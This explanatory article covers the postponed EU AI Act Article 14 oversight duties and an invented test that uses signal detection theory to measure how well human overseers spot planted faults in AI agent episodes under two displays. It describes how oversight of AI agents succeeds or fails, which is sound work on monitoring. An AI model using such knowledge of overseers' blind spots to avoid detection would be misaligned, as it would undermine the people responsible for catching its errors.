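These duties don't apply yet. According to the Council of the EU, they were originally due to start for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended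 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation softened a separate duty on training. Companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 doesn't require a saliency map or set a minimum rate for detecting faults. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses the difficulty of enforcing the duty to enable awareness of this bias. A supplier could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen without improving any decisions. An organization that wants to know whether the people overseeing its AI can find faults will have to test those people.

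### An acceptance test for two displays

Suppose a company is choosing between two displays. It prepares 100 recorded episodes, 20 from agents with planted faults and 80 from sound agents, and asks overseers to flag the faulty ones. A correctly flagged fault is a hit, and a flagged sound episode is a false alarm. The numbers here are invented:

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
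| False alarms | 32 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Flags that were correct | 33% | 60% |
| Accuracy over all episodes | 64% | 84% |
| Overconfidence, if people state 80% | 16 points | −4 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.095 | 1.535 |

Display A finds more faults, but that could be because its users flag almost anything. They flagged 48 of the 100 episodes. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty episodes from sound ones (their sensitivity) from how readily they flag (their criterion). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, sensitivity is

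$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. For the two displays,

$$d'_A = z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095,$$

$$d'_B = z(0.60) - z(0.10) = 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535.$$

The formula assumes that each episode gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow one normal curve for sound episodes and another, equally wide, for faulty ones. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, $d'$ is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds apart. People therefore discriminate better with display B, although they find fewer faults.

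Accuracy and overconfidence would be poor measures by themselves. An overseer who never flagged anything would miss every fault but still judge 80% of the episodes correctly, which is better than the users of display A. If that overseer also reported 80% confidence, they would show no overconfidence.

A display can also change the criterion without changing sensitivity much. When Chen and colleagues gave their AI overseers longer accounts of how a recommendation was reached, the overseers still caught nearly all the planted errors, but one went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Counting only the errors it caught would not have shown this increase.

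The company would need more than one overseer for each display. With only one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in $d'$ runs from about −0.5 to 1.4, so B's better score could easily be luck. If overseers were equally skilled and made independent judgments, about ten per display would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Real overseers vary, so the company should plan for more.

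The formula for $d'$ breaks down if someone catches every fault or none. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, but with 20 faulty and 80 sound episodes, it would give an overseer who flagged nothing a $d'$ of about 0.5, so the company should always look at the raw counts too. The company should also define a fault before the test starts. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use a web agent, participants' idea of a correct result often changed as they worked, which would make it impossible to count hits consistently.

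Display A might still be the better choice if missing a fault is very costly. It leaves 4 faults undetected and causes 32 false alarms, while B leaves 8 undetected and causes 8 false alarms. If each missed fault costs $m$ and each false alarm costs $f$, A is cheaper when

$$4m + 32f < 8m + 8f, \quad \text{or} \quad m > 6f.$$

If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a colleague's time, A is worth using when a missed fault does more harm than wasting an hour of it. A missed fault by an agent that can make large payments would easily do that much harm. But faults are probably much rarer in real use than in the test. If only 1 episode in 100 were faulty, a missed fault would have to be about 149 times as harmful as a false alarm for A to be worth using.

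Before choosing display A, the company should ask display B's users to flag more readily. If the assumption about the two curves holds, they could catch 16 of the 20 faults with about 20 false alarms, instead of the 32 with display A. Display A makes sense only if display B's users can't or won't lower their threshold that far.
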